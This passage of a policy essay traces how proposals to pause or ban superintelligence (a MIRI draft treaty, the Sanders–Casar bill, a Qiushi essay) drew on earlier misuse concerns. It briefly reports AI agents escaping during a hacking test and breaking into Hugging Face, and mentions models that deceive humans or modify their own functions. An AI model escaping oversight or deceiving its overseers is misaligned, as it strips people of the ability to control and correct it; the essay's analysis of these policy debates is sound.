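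Misuse is therefore half of the case for this treaty, and either danger could justify a pause. But the treaty depends on the audits the institutes can carry out, and Britain's institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose treaty proposal was about extinction, would require developers to give positive evidence of safety. That rule would be much stricter, because a developer without such evidence would have to stop.

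In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, published its Statement on Superintelligence. Its tens of thousands of signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported developing it. This demand does not mention misuse. A superintelligence that obeyed a dictator perfectly would arguably be controllable, although signatories would presumably not call it safe.

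Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, published a draft agreement the following month to show what such a prohibition could look like. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold in President Biden's order. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

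The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise models trained below the threshold could keep improving. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They chose a low threshold because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

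The paper's abstract lists misuse by malicious actors beside extinction and geopolitical instability, but the body ranks it much lower. According to the paper, humanity could probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes from cyberattacks or engineered pathogens, whereas a loss of control to superintelligence might be permanent. Misalignment is the paper's main reason for a halt, but it notes that a halt would also reduce other dangers, so people who are not worried about misalignment might support it.

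Scher and colleagues state the distant risk openly and cite misuse to attract allies, which is roughly the reverse of Amodei's approach in 2023, when he treated nearer risks as practice for distant ones. But the agreement they propose would do less against misuse than those allies might hope, because it would preserve access to current AI, and criminals already use commercial models for hacking.

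### The American bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause work on any system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had clear rules. The government would also pursue international agreements to ban superintelligence elsewhere.

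The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar by including systems that merely "match" people across a broad range of tasks, which most writers would call AGI.

Sanders and Casar argued mainly from loss of control. Their announcement of 3 September begins with machines that people cannot control and describes at length how OpenAI's agents escaped, before adding that people have used AI to create new viruses, which could lead to biological weapons that kill tens of millions. It doesn't identify these viruses. If they are the ones whose genomes researchers generated with biological AI models, they infect bacteria, not people.

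Misuse plays a larger part in the bill's text. Besides superintelligence itself, the bill bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Roll Call, these characteristics include a system's ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. "Uplift", a term from misuse research, has become part of a test for superintelligence. This makes little technical sense, because a model could help a beginner grow a virus without being anywhere near superhuman at most tasks.

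The list also covers more than its title suggests. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, points out that a single trait would make a system illegal. One trait is the ability to automate AI research, which Sanders and Casar themselves say today's models have. The weapons trait could also make current models illegal, since Anthropic already treats its best models as able to help someone make a known weapon.

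Casar has also cited misuse to argue for the ban. When Anthropic reported in September that it had blocked scientists whose work could support biological weapons, he complained that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction" (Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026)). But in November he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones. Concern about recursive self-improvement comes entirely from the older worry about superintelligence.

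Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the September bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban.

Other bills suggest that Congress's concern was already shifting from weapons towards superintelligence. The findings of an earlier bill, published by GovInfo, cite officials' warnings that advanced AI could enable "biological, chemical, cyber, radiological, or nuclear weapons". A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, would create a testing program that would also help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence or escape human oversight. The three bills are consistent with a trend but too few to establish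 one.

### A warning in the Chinese Communist Party's journal

Concern about loss of control has also become more explicit in China. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published 青原's essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (Qing Yuan, 2026). Its account of security risks begins with faked recordings of politicians, then describes criminals using AI to attack water and power systems in several unnamed cities. After a passage on autonomous weapons, it turns to a danger it calls "more alarming". It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

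Qing discusses the risks in almost the same order as Ho and colleagues, who put misuse before accidents. But Qing explicitly considers the later danger worse, which the 2023 white paper did not. The essay's remedies still treat the two together. An extract on the journal's website, 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), asks governments to prevent misuse and to keep AI under human control at all times. It suggests that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and doesn't ask anyone to stop developing AI.

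According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the journal's warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may see it as only the journal's view, not a change in policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. But Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of these risks before the warning, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

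### Did the misuse phase prepare the ground?

The work on misuse produced some of the best evidence for the later proposals. Developers test their models' hacking abilities largely because criminals might use them, and OpenAI's agents escaped during such a test. Sanders cited the escape as a reason to ban superintelligence. Campaigners have used the results of these tests in the same way. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) used this to argue that the world was unprepared for superintelligence.

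Some of the institutions came from the same period. Scholefield and colleagues could propose a network of safety institutes because Britain, the United States and several other governments had already set up such institutes. Sanders and Casar present their bill as holding companies to earlier promises, including one Anthropic made in 2023 to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle.

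The aims of these proposals are older, however, and often belong to the same people. Miotti had co-written the 2023 plan for a world monopoly on AGI, so he did not need the debate about pathogens to persuade him. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt AI data center construction. According to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, the bill begins by citing warnings from Hinton, Bengio and company heads, along with the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement. These sources had warned about advanced AI itself since 2023, while other writers put misuse first.

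The misuse phase therefore probably made the later proposals easier to argue for and design, but did not cause people to want them. The October 2025 statement appeared nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so at least some of the renewed demand for a ban did not depend on the results of hacking tests. It is less clear whether Sanders and Casar would have introduced their bill without the break-in, since their announcement relies heavily on it.
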